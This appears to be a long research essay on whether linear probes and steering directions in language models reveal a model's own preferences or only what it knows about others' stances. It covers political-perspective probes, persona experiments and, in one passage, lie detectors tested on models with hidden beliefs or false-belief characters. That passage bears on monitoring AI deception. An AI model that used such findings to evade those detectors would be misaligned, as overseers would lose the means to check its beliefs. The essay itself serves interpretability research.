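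These tests measured answers, not activations, because they covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose weights are not public. None of them expressed the same outcome in different English words. Two versions of a prompt can also produce highly correlated utilities across hundreds of outcomes and still often rank similar outcomes differently. Suppose the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each version of the prompt adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The utilities from two versions will correlate at 0.92, but the versions will rank two outcomes whose true utilities differ by 0.3 in opposite orders 36% of the time.

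Mazeika and colleagues instead averaged over the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, for instance, it picked whichever came first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers interpret "always pick A" as the model expressing indifference, and they found that utilities fitted the choices better after averaging over both orders. The example supports this interpretation when the options are close in value. But averaging turns any habit of picking the first option into a tie, whatever causes the habit, so the better fit does not show that the model represents indifference.

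### What "stable" can mean

Researchers who claim that a representation is stable need to specify what changed and what stayed the same. For the fourth premise, an item is paraphrased and its readout should stay the same. Researchers can measure this by scoring several wordings of each item with a fixed probe, then comparing the variance between wordings of one item with the variance between items. If wealth tax readouts range from 0.7 to 0.9 across ten wordings while readouts for different policies range from −2 to 2, the wealth tax readout is stable under paraphrase.

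The outcome of such a test depends heavily on the kind of rewording. Most of the direct evidence concerns truthfulness, not values. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) put right and wrong answers into simple frames such as "To be precise, ...". In the part of activation space that best separated right from wrong, the variance due to correctness was 17 times the variance due to the frame. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance), fell from 0.998 on the original training answers to 0.926 on reframed answers to new questions. The new questions, rather than the frames, may explain part of that drop.

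*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) made larger changes to the questions by substituting words, restructuring sentences, and translating the questions into another language and back. The AUC of an "honesty" direction fell from almost perfect on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) also concludes that representations of truthfulness depend on how closely a text superficially resembles the model's training data. A probe that still works when "To be precise" is added may therefore fail on an ordinary paraphrase.

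Comparing whole activation vectors is a poor substitute for comparing readouts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. This can happen when all activations share a large common component. For example, if each activation is the sum of the same vector of length 3 and its own vector of length 1, and all these vectors are orthogonal, any two activations have a cosine of 0.9. A cosine of 0.95 between two paraphrases would then be only slightly higher than the cosine between unrelated questions.

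Stability can also mean that a researcher who repeats the procedure on other data finds the same direction. The usual measure is split-half agreement, which is the cosine between the directions found from two halves of the items. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure for pleased and annoyed messages in four models. Agreement was 0.74 to 0.87 in English, 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba figure, a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of new messages correctly. Differences of means were more reproducible than probe weights in all 23 comparisons.

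A low split-half cosine may reflect too little data rather than instability in the model. If each half gives the true direction, with length 1, plus independent noise of squared length n, the expected cosine is roughly 1/(1 + n). A cosine of 0.10 then means that the noise has nine times the squared length of the signal, and doubling the data would raise the cosine to about 0.18. The same noise limits comparisons between contexts. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which studied mathematical concepts, found a split-half agreement of about 0.70. With samples of the same size from two different contexts, the expected cosine would be only about 0.70 even if the model used exactly the same direction in both.

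High agreement can also mislead, because a procedure can reproducibly find the wrong property. Before Said and colleagues controlled for sentence length, they found a Yoruba "sentiment" direction in one model with an agreement of 0.94 on the data they used to select layers. That direction was almost identical to a direction for sentence length, with an absolute cosine of 0.997 between them.

Transfer to new topics and formats is a separate property. Researchers measure it by fitting a probe on one set of prompts and testing its accuracy on another. In *Advising or Convincing?*, the directions fitted on the three framings of a request pointed the same way. The probes still transferred between subjects such as public policy and software engineering, but their directions differed. Successful transfer therefore does not establish that one direction works for every subject. For example, suppose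 two groups of activations are six standard deviations apart along the best direction for software questions, and the noise is equal in every direction. A policy probe with a cosine of only 0.3 to that direction still separates them by 1.8 standard deviations, enough for 82% accuracy with a suitable threshold. The paper used a single template for each framing, so it tested transfer between kinds of request but not between paraphrases of the same request.

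Directions for descriptive concepts can transfer from text to image generation. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, took directions for concepts such as emotion and age from text and added them to models' activations during image generation. In one model, the text directions had on average 84% of the effect of directions taken from images. Transfer mostly failed for left and right. A direction can therefore transfer widely even if the property it represents has nothing to do with the model's preferences.

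The last kind of stability is persistence across contexts, where the item stays the same but the text before it changes, for example to assign a persona or add a long conversation. Researchers use the same probe to score the same items in each context. They need both the correlation between the scores from two contexts and the average shift. If a context lowers every readout by 1, the correlation is still perfect and every choice between two policies stays the same, but a policy that scored 0.5 goes from favourable to unfavourable.

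### A stable scale with unstable ratings

A probe that works in every context shows that the model encodes "better" and "worse" in the same way across contexts, but not that its values stay the same. Suppose a researcher fits one probe and uses it to score four policies, first while the model writes as a policy analyst and then while it writes as a libertarian columnist. The scores in this example are invented.

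| Policy | Readout as analyst | Readout as columnist |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | 1.8 | −1.6 |
| Rent control | 0.9 | −2.1 |
| School vouchers | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Flat income tax | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose also that in each persona the model chooses the policy with the higher readout in all six possible pairs. The probe then predicts every choice in both personas, and refitting it in either one would recover the same direction. The scale is therefore stable across the personas, even though every rating changes sign, every policy changes rank, and the two columns have a correlation of −0.83.

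Conversely, a model could rank the four policies identically in both personas but encode the ranking along different directions. A probe fitted on the analyst would then fail on the columnist, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the values had changed. Something similar happens between the layers of a single model. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* found that a concept's vector had a cosine of only 0.88 to 0.90 with its counterpart one layer later, while the similarities among all the concepts stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. To distinguish a change of ratings from a change of direction, researchers need to fit a new probe in each context and compare both the rankings and the directions.

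The cosine between two directions gives evidence only about the scale, as does accuracy in a new context when the labels come from the model's choices in that context. The fourth and fifth premises also require stable ratings. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether ratings in the models' answers were stable under rewording. They also looked for a utility scale in the activations, but did not test whether the ratings there were stable under rewording.

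## Representing a stance versus holding it

Suppose a researcher runs that test, and the readout for a wealth tax barely changes across ten wordings while the model's answers switch between yes and no. The readout could be stable without the model having any preference, because paraphrases share a meaning and a model that understands them will represent that meaning similarly each time. Anything associated with that meaning, such as who usually supports a wealth tax or how popular it is, will then stay the same too.

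Suppose a historian of American politics can place any sentence on the spectrum between the two main parties but belongs to neither. A researcher scans her brain while she reads speeches and trains a probe to predict each speaker's party. The probe works on new speeches, and it gives the same score when someone paraphrases a speech or when she rereads it a month later. These results wouldn't show that she agrees with the speakers, because the score depends on the speech she is reading and the data don't include her own vote.

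The probe has found a descriptive representation, which encodes what something is like, including who favours it. The second premise requires an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable something is to the model itself in its current context.

The two kinds of representation are hard to separate when they agree. If a model takes the Democratic side on 88% of policy questions, a probe that reads only which party supports a policy will predict the model's own choices with 88% accuracy. *Advising or Convincing?* reports the same figure for Ministral. So a probe may miss the model's valuation even when its labels come from the model's own behaviour. Other studies take their labels from other people's views, not from the model's choices.

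### Whose stance the political directions encode

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three open chat models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and started the answer with "In 2019" and the politician's name. They recorded the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention component, and fitted a ridge regression to each head's output to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists compute these scores from voting records, on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In each model, predictions from the best head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores of politicians not used to fit the regression.

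Because the prompt contains little besides a name, the probes might have learned only facts about well-known people. To test this, Kim and colleagues had the models write as 400 news outlets. The same probes' predictions correlated with independent ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80. Kim and colleagues also scored balanced essays token by token. In an essay on immigration, the scores were liberal while the text gave the supporters' arguments and conservative while it gave the opponents'.

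The direction is therefore fairly general, but it encodes the position of whoever's words the model is producing, such as a senator, a broadcaster or one side of a debate. If it encoded the model's own opinion, that opinion would have to change partway through an essay. Averaging the readouts across many issues does not recover the model's opinion either. Kim and colleagues saw signs of a conservative skew in Mistral's readouts, but the statements Mistral wrote without any intervention leaned liberal on average. Defenders of the context-relative reading could reply that a model writing as a senator temporarily takes on the senator's values, so the direction is evaluative within that role. The probing experiment cannot settle this because the models never had to make a choice in the role.

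In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. At layer 18 of 32, the probe separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model which party the author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time.

The 64.4% for the model's answers and the 0.945 for the probe both measure how well the tweeter's party was identified, not the model's own opinions. They are also on different scales. The average scores of the two parties' tweets were 1.94 standard deviations apart. If the scores were normally distributed and each party had equally many tweets, the best cut-off would classify about 83% of them correctly, making the gap about 19 percentage points rather than 30. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers reflect. But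 the probe learned from labelled tweets, whereas the model answered without examples, which may account for part of the difference.

Tam's direction thus encodes the party of the person who wrote the tweet, or whatever features of a tweet go with party. Researchers sometimes overlook what their labels recorded when they interpret a direction. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, derived directions from left-leaning and right-leaning statements on economic, diplomatic, civil and social topics. They then describe scoring a new statement as a way to detect "the model's internal stance". But the labels gave each statement's leaning, so the score shows how the model classifies the statement, which is a task the historian could also do.

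### What removing the direction shows about the model's lean

Tam also had the model complete 150 political prompts while removing the direction from its activations at layer 18, which sets the readout there to zero. If the direction held the model's own stance, the completions should have lost their lean, but only some did. "Bernie Sanders represents" led to a plain biography, and a prompt about the minimum wage led to a balanced answer. "Medicare for All would" still got a conservative completion, "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and "Repealing Obamacare would" got a liberal one, with warnings of a public health crisis. Tam also describes the completion about packing the Supreme Court as left-leaning, but the printed text calls the idea a disaster for democracy, which is closer to the Republican position.

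Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true. The model may have a left lean that is spread across its weights. Partisanship may occupy several directions, and the probe found only one. Later layers may rebuild the signal from other information. The printed examples give little support for a left lean, because the partisanship that remains after the removal leans both left and right, and five examples would be too few to estimate a lean anyway.

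A readout of zero is also not neutral for this model. In a companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam scored 84 prompts along the same direction. The readouts averaged 0.169 and nearly all fell on the Republican side, although the model wrote balanced text throughout and some prompts were about things like how to cook a steak. The average Republican tweet scored only 0.080, and the average Democratic tweet −0.086. Setting a typical readout to zero therefore moves the model towards the Democratic side by about the distance between the two parties' average tweets. A liberal completion after the removal might result from that push rather than an underlying lean.

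To find out why neutral writing scores as Republican, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a constant plus a few features from a large dictionary. The constant contributed 0.114 of the 0.169 score. The features contributed another 0.041, mostly from one that responds to formal text with numbered points and cited sources. Republicans used this style more often in the tweets. Five features that Tam had linked to policy content contributed nothing. Tam attributes the constant to the average position of congressional tweets, but that average must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, so it cannot fully explain the 0.114. The style feature is the clearer finding, because it shows how a direction trained on party can respond to text with no political content. Neither of Tam's papers shows whether the model itself favors either party.

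### Random labels and text encoders

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorisation. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The network's selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

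*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method on the grounds that control tasks, unlike real language tasks, are best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a randomly initialised model, so the result depends on the representation as well as the probe.

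For values, a researcher could give each policy a random label and keep it across all paraphrases. A probe that predicts the random label of a new paraphrase has only recognised the policy. Kim and colleagues ran a simpler check by shuffling the politicians' scores. The correlation fell to about 0.15, which could be due to chance when picking the best of about a thousand heads. Their direction clearly passes this check, but the historian's would too. Random labels can expose memorisation, but they cannot show whether a model favours a policy or only knows who does.

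Shuffling labels within groups comes closer to the control needed here. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Such a probe could do well just by detecting the position and predicting its usual success rate. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among the items at each position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC. In a study of political values, a researcher could group policies by the party that supports them and shuffle the model's own choices within each group. A probe that detects only party would do equally well on the real and shuffled choices, so any advantage on the real ones would have to come from something else.

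A text-encoder baseline tests whether the labels can be predicted from the text alone. The researcher gives the same items to a separate model that turns text into vectors, then fits the same kind of probe to those vectors. If this probe predicts the labels as well as the original probe did, the original probe's success is no special evidence that the first model holds a valuation. An encoder would probably do well on Tam's tweets, because the wording of a tweet often reveals its author's party. The comparison is more informative when the labels are the model's own choices, as in the task experiments of Gilg and colleagues.

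Neither outcome is conclusive. A large language model may beat a small encoder only because it understands the items better. A genuine preference can also be fully predictable from the text. For example, someone who opposes all taxes genuinely opposes a new one, even though anyone could predict that she would.

### Properties that fit the same labels

Most work on rival explanations concerns truth, for which correct labels are easier to obtain than for values. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B with true and false statements about subjects such as cities, animals and companies. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, a new subject. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below chance. Adding the original scientific facts, along with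 negated statements about companies, to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect a property that goes with truth in plain affirmative sentences.

Many properties could fit such data. Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed", "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "believed by person X", among others. The same problem arises for values. A readout that scores the wealth tax favourably in every wording might encode that people often praise the tax, that economists have written in support of it, or that users expect an assistant to speak well of it. To distinguish these properties from a valuation, researchers need items for which the two differ, such as popular policies that the model rejects.

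One might hope to find the right property by its logical consistency, without any labels. Contrast-consistent search is a method of this kind. It takes each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", and looks for a probe p that minimises the sum over questions of

[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises indecision. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that this criterion cannot single out knowledge. If h is any property that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, then setting p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes both terms zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0.

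Stability under rewording has the same weakness. It can rule out properties that depend on a text's wording, but not those that depend only on its meaning.

Farquhar and colleagues show that an unsupervised probe can detect a property other than the intended one. They took film reviews and inserted a randomly chosen sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion but performed badly on the sentiment of the review itself. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched. They still expect the problem to persist in more advanced methods, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text. Researchers who study values can run the same check by adding a stranger's opinion of the wealth tax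 to the prompt and seeing whether the readout changes to match it.

Recent tests suggest that lie detectors still have difficulty distinguishing a stance a model represents from one it holds. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested detectors based on activations or output probabilities on 13 models with hidden beliefs that could be verified in their written reasoning. When prompts induced the lies, detectors did better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), three models played characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes tested failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers were compared under the same character prompt.

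### How a readout can be inflated

Errors in the design of a test can also make a probe look much better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents several such errors in its own earlier versions. The paper uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs each token through the same stack of layers four times. The data are pairs of replies to the same request, labeled with the one a person preferred. In the first version, a small neural network called the evaluator identified the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe 84.5% of the time. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

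The evaluator scored high because the test always put the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first. When Kirin swapped the replies, the evaluator's accuracy dropped to 19.2%. Scoring each pair in both orders cancels any constant bonus for coming first, as in Huang's yes/no experiments, and gives the corrected accuracy of 64.7%.

The linear probe's score came from leakage between the training and test data. Kirin had built two rows from each pair of replies, one by subtracting one reply's activations from the other's and the second by reversing the signs of the first. The data was split by row, so the test set contained sign-reversed copies of training rows. Another probe, which rated one reply at a time, scored 21.75%, far below chance, because its training data often included the other reply from the same conversation with the opposite label.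 The second version of the paper fixed the split but cut off the ends of long conversations, which sometimes removed the replies entirely and understated the linear probe's score by four to five points.

Tam's tweets raise a similar concern. *The Amplifying Mirror* describes five-fold cross-validation but does not say whether each politician's tweets all stayed in one fold. If they did not, a probe could separate the parties by recognising individual politicians, without a general representation of partisanship.

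Even with these corrections, Kirin's probe measures human preference, as the paper's title indicates. It does better than picking the longer reply, which works 51.8% of the time, so the activations contain some information about what people like besides length. But a model can contain this information without sharing the preference, just as the historian can know what Republicans like.

### Value signals in the brain

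Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about neurons. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, fire in line with the value of an offer when monkeys choose between amounts of different juices. They estimated that value from the monkeys' choices. Many researchers came to think that the brain computes the value of each option on a common scale and then compares the values.

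In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued that the brain may not normally represent value on such a scale. An animal might instead learn directly what to do in each situation, or follow simple rules of thumb. A researcher could still calculate a value for each option from the animal's choices and find neurons whose activity correlates with that value because they respond to something related, such as how strongly an option attracts attention.

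Defenders of value signals can cite causal experiments. In 2020, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues reported that weak electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex raised the value of individual offers and predictably biased monkeys' choices, while stronger stimulation made the choices more variable. This is good evidence that the region contributes to choice, but weaker evidence of what its neurons encode, since stimulating neurons that guide actions directly could also shift choices.

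Researchers who disagree about how a thirsty monkey's brain produces a choice can still agree that the monkey wants juice. With a language model, it is unclear whether the preference exists at all, so a correlation between activations and a calculated value supports even less than it would in a monkey's brain.

### Tests for a valuation

Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from Harding for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. They illustrate the second condition with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The investor can make accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions, but these forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, because he trades on his own predictions. A probe may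 likewise turn a model's activations into accurate scores that the model never uses. Zhang notes in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* that it is still unclear how political representations contribute to models' decisions.

Before asking whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers need to show that the probe tracks the model's own stance. Its labels should come from the model's own choices, and it should predict choices on new items better than predictions based on party, popularity or a text encoder. The most useful items are those on which the model disagrees with the group it usually agrees with, because a probe that only tracks the group's stance will get them wrong.

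The readout should also change when the model's preferences change but its knowledge does not. If the historian joined a party, she would still place every speech where she had before, but she would feel differently about some of them. Researchers could try something similar by fine-tuning a model to choose policies it used to reject and checking afterward that it still knows which party supports each one. A readout of party support should then stay the same, while a readout of the model's valuation should reverse for those policies.

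## A preference direction found from task choices

Gilg and colleagues have come closest to running these tests. They took their labels from a model's own choices, compared their probe with a text encoder, and checked whether the probe's readout changed when the model's preferences changed. They also steered the model by adding the direction to its activations during a run, and they tried the probe on several personas. Their study therefore bears on the second, third and fifth premises. Their conclusions have become more cautious. In the abstract listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, they describe the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the current version, they conclude that "some preference information transfers" and that the evidence is not yet conclusive.

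### Predicting choices from a single task

The tasks were 6,000 user prompts from five public collections. They included everyday chatbot requests, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. The open-weight models Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B were shown two tasks at a time and had to choose one and complete it. The model therefore carried out its choice, which doesn't happen when a model is asked about hypothetical outcomes such as getting a kayak. The researchers used Thurstone's model to turn the choices into a utility for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier forum post about the project, used a larger set of tasks with about 15 comparisons each. Three repetitions with new random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the first set.

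To train the probe, Gilg and colleagues gave each model one task at a time, never a pair, and recorded the residual stream at the end of the prompt. On new tasks, the probe's outputs correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left one topic, such as coding or fiction, out of the training data and predicted the utilities of its tasks, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The direction depended somewhat on the mix of tasks: refitting it without one of the five task collections gave directions with cosine similarities of 0.71 to 0.96 with the original.

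A probe could do fairly well just by recognising the type of task, because Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and to avoid harmful requests. Testing the probe on unseen topics makes this shortcut less useful. The researchers also compared the probes with a text-encoder baseline, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The probes on the two chat models outperformed it, by a wider margin on unseen topics than on familiar ones.

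The size of that lead depends on the encoder. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* first used one with 22 million parameters, which scored 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma. A commenter objected that this encoder was too small for a fair comparison. The author agreed and tried the Qwen encoder, which nearly matched the 0.63 scored by the pre-trained version of Gemma, which has no training as an assistant. A good encoding of the text therefore predicts much more of Gemma's preferences than the first comparison suggested.

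The remaining difference between the chat model and the encoder may not be a valuation. Chat training might only teach a model to collect information about a request at the end of the user's message, where the probe reads. The post raises this possibility and does not claim to exclude it. The commenter suggested predicting each model's choices from its own activations and from those of another model. If each model's own activations predicted its choices best, a better understanding of the tasks would no longer explain the lead. However, it is difficult to find two capable models whose preferences differ enough for this test.

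### Changing what the model prefers

A score that only describes a task should stay the same when the task does, even if the model comes to like the task more. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt, covering eight subjects, including cats, gardening and rainy weather. They compared the change in each task's readout with the change in how often the model chose that task. For tasks about the named subject, the two changes correlated at about 0.95 on Gemma, and the results on Qwen were similar.

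A correlation this high is easier to reach than it looks, because the prompts come in opposite pairs. Suppose liking a subject raises both measures by 1, disliking it lowers both by 1, and each measure has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation is then 0.92, even though the readout contains no information about which of two cheese tasks the model prefers. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also reports a harder test, which measured utilities for a whole set of tasks again under the new prompts. These utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the old ones. The original probe's predictions, based on activations from the new prompts, correlated with the new utilities at 0.63.

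In other prompts, the tastes conflicted. Some told the model to hate cheese and then gave it a mathematics problem about cheese, while others told it to love either cheese or mathematics and find the other tedious. Changes in the probe's readout still correlated with changes in the model's choices, at 0.86 and 0.88 in the two designs. The subtlest version used ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence, which might say that the character was fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. When the researchers compared the probe's readouts for the two biographies, the matching task ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

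Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to the edited sentence. This claim is too strong, because the sentence describes the character's tastes. The historian in the previous section could also work out which task a lover of TED talks would choose. A representation of how well a task suits the character in the prompt would respond to all of these changes. The conflicting prompts are harder to explain this way, because "You hate cheese" does not specify how much the cheese should count against the mathematics, yet the readout still followed the model's own trade-off. But a representation of what such a character would probably choose might also follow that trade-off.

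The probe also responds to text that doesn't involve choosing a task. When the researchers asked the models to say true or false statements, or presented the statements as the models' own answers, the true ones scored higher on average, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. If the scores for true and false statements were normally distributed with equal spread, a random true statement would outscore a random false one 91% of the time on Gemma and 82% on Qwen.

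Gilg and colleagues count this as evidence of a valuation, since things with little else in common can all be "good". In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) similarly found that diverse evaluative judgments lie along one dominant dimension in a range of models. But if one direction represents both liking and assent, the readout is harder to interpret. A high score for a sentence in favour of a wealth tax might mean that the model favours the tax or only that it accepts the sentence as true.

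### Pushing the choice

To steer Gemma's choices, the researchers showed it two tasks, added the preference direction to the activations over the words of one task and subtracted it over the words of the other. They steered at layer 23 of 62, with a strength of up to 6% of the average length of an activation vector. At full strength, Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when the steering was against it and about 99% of the time when the steering favoured it. The effect was similarly large when one task was harmful and the other benign. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

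The tests covered 150 pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues set the 6% limit after seeing the results, and 38 of the pairs contained a task they had already used to choose the layer, so they describe the range as exploratory. An effect this large is unlikely to disappear on new pairs, but the exact endpoints are less reliable than the swing between them.

Pushing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect. When both tasks were benign, nearly all of this effect came from making a task less attractive. The researchers suggest that ordinary requests may already score so high that a further increase does little.

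The effect of steering depends heavily on the layer. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used the direction from layer 31, close to where probes predict best. Steering with it changed the probability of a choice by only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma was already undecided. The later search found that steering works between layers 17 and 26 and peaks at layer 23, so steering works best at an earlier layer than prediction does.

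The same method barely worked on Qwen. At the layer where the probe predicted best, with a correlation of 0.946, the choice probability swung by 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times larger did not restore the effect. The pilot used only ten pairs, too few for a precise estimate but enough to detect a swing as large as Gemma's. It did not demonstrate that the probe's direction influences Qwen's choices, even though the probe was more accurate than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, and that other researchers have found single directions less effective in such models.

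Even on Gemma, the direction is not necessary for the choices. When the researchers removed it from every token, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same, including when they removed it at layer 23. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same. The researchers suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so Gemma can still make it without this one. They also acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to matter, though removing random directions did change some choices.

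Other directions also predict the utilities. The researchers removed the first direction, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the procedure. Accuracy on new tasks from familiar topics hardly fell, so several orthogonal directions do about equally well there. On unseen topics, accuracy collapsed after the first removal, which suggests that the later probes relied on features of particular topics. Across a set of prompted characters, however, the second direction predicted preferences almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The preference changes that characters produce therefore span at least two dimensions, and a single readout misses part of them.

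Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviewed the evidence that language models have states resembling pleasure and displeasure. He regards the steering result as the strongest evidence so far for something like a shared scale of value that drives choices, but concludes from the removal experiment that the direction is at most part of the mechanism. His assessment fairly describes how far the study supports the third premise. In one model, changing the quantity changes the choice, but the choice does not normally seem to depend on that quantity alone.

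### Different characters, different ratings

For the persona experiments on Gemma, Gilg and colleagues chose six characters with dissimilar preferences: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and the evil Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The seventh persona was the default Assistant, which had no description in its prompt. The researchers measured each persona's utilities separately, then ran the tasks through Gemma with each character's description in the prompt and scored the activations with the probe trained on the Assistant.

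The evil persona is the most informative case because its utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.15. If the readouts simply repeated the Assistant's ratings, with the usual accuracy of 0.87 and unrelated errors, they would correlate with the evil persona's utilities at about −0.13. The actual correlation was 0.24, so the same direction gave different ratings when Gemma took on the role, and they moved towards the evil persona's choices. They did not move very far, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variance.

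The result may also be sensitive to details of the method. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the probe from the default model scored −0.16 at predicting Damien Kross's preferences. That experiment used another set of tasks and read the activations at a slightly different point. A probe trained on a less extreme villain scored 0.68.

The evidence for the wider pattern is stronger. When the probe was trained on one persona and tested on another, it predicted the second persona's utilities better than the first persona's utilities did in all 42 combinations. The average correlation was about 0.44. Steering with the Assistant's direction also worked in every character, moving the probability of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average.

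The direction appears to do more than make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. If that were its only effect, pushing either task would move Damien Kross towards the harmful one, but he took the benign task when the researchers pushed it. The results on open questions do fit closer obedience to the prompt, since pushing made the evil persona more evil and left the Assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that other explanations remain, such as steering making a task more salient. A commenter on the forum post similarly worried that the probe detects what is likely to come next in the text, not what the model wants. The author replied that the probe is applied to one task at a time, without any choice in view. This rules out a comparison between options, but the probe could still be detecting how likely a single request is to get a full answer.

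### How much the personas share

The readouts only partly switch to the new character. In the 30 combinations that leave out the Assistant, they correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona that supplied the training data, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona Gemma was playing. A probe trained on data from the slacker would tend to keep giving long proofs low scores even while Gemma, playing the mathematician, chose them.

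This leftover mostly reflects the data used to train the probe. If it were a trace of fixed values beneath the roles, as a defender of the noise reading might argue, it should point towards the same values whichever persona supplied that data. Gilg and colleagues looked for a pull towards the Assistant and did not find one. After they allowed for the utilities of the training and test personas, the readouts resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, with Aura and the strategist about level. They found no clear set of preferences that holds across the characters, although a single linear direction could miss one that takes another form.

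Gilg and colleagues also fitted a separate probe for each persona and compared the directions. The cosines averaged 0.09, which is above chance but close to a right angle, and never exceeded 0.31. They argue that this does not show separate features, because different weights can produce similar scores when the activations are correlated. The transfer between personas partly supports this argument, but it is evidence for overlapping scales, not for the stronger claim that every character uses a single direction in the same way. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total of 2,000 tasks, raised the average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71, as we would expect if a probe from one persona mixes a shared component with something specific to that persona.

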